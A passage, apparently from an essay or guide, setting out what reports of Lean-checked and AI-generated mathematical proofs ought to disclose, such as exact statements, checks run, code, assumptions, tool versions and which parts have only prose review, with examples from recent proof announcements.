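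People announcing a result should aim to provide an audited Lean proof of the main theorem and a written account that named people have understood. If Lean's library makes full formalisation impractical, they can formalise the riskiest lemmas, ask several specialists to read the rest, and call the result a claimed proof until the specialists have finished.

### What a report of a checked proof should disclose

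"Checked in Lean" and "verified by AI" leave out most of what a reader needs to know. A useful report includes the following.

- **The exact statement**, in words and in Lean, with any differences between them. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a standard logic problem called 3-SAT must take to solve. Its Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who uses the stronger one is relying on prose.
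- **The checks and their results**, including failed and unfinished ones, and how many candidate proofs the system tried. On the first day of the Riemann audit, Sutherland listed some checks as still running.
- **The code**, with the commands and hardware needed to repeat the checks. Sutherland also published hashes, short fingerprints that let readers confirm they have the same files.
- **The assumptions**, including axioms, cited theorems that nobody formalised, and restrictions on intermediate results. The Fermat project contains theorems named after Mazur and Ribet, but they cover only the cases that the proof needs. Its documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.
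- **The tool versions.** Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus short proof appear as checked in Lean. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Readers can see from his page that separately written checkers also accepted that proof.
- **The parts that only prose review covers**, and who read them. The preprint page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Such labels are a good start, but someone who wants to borrow a lemma needs to know whether anyone has understood that lemma.
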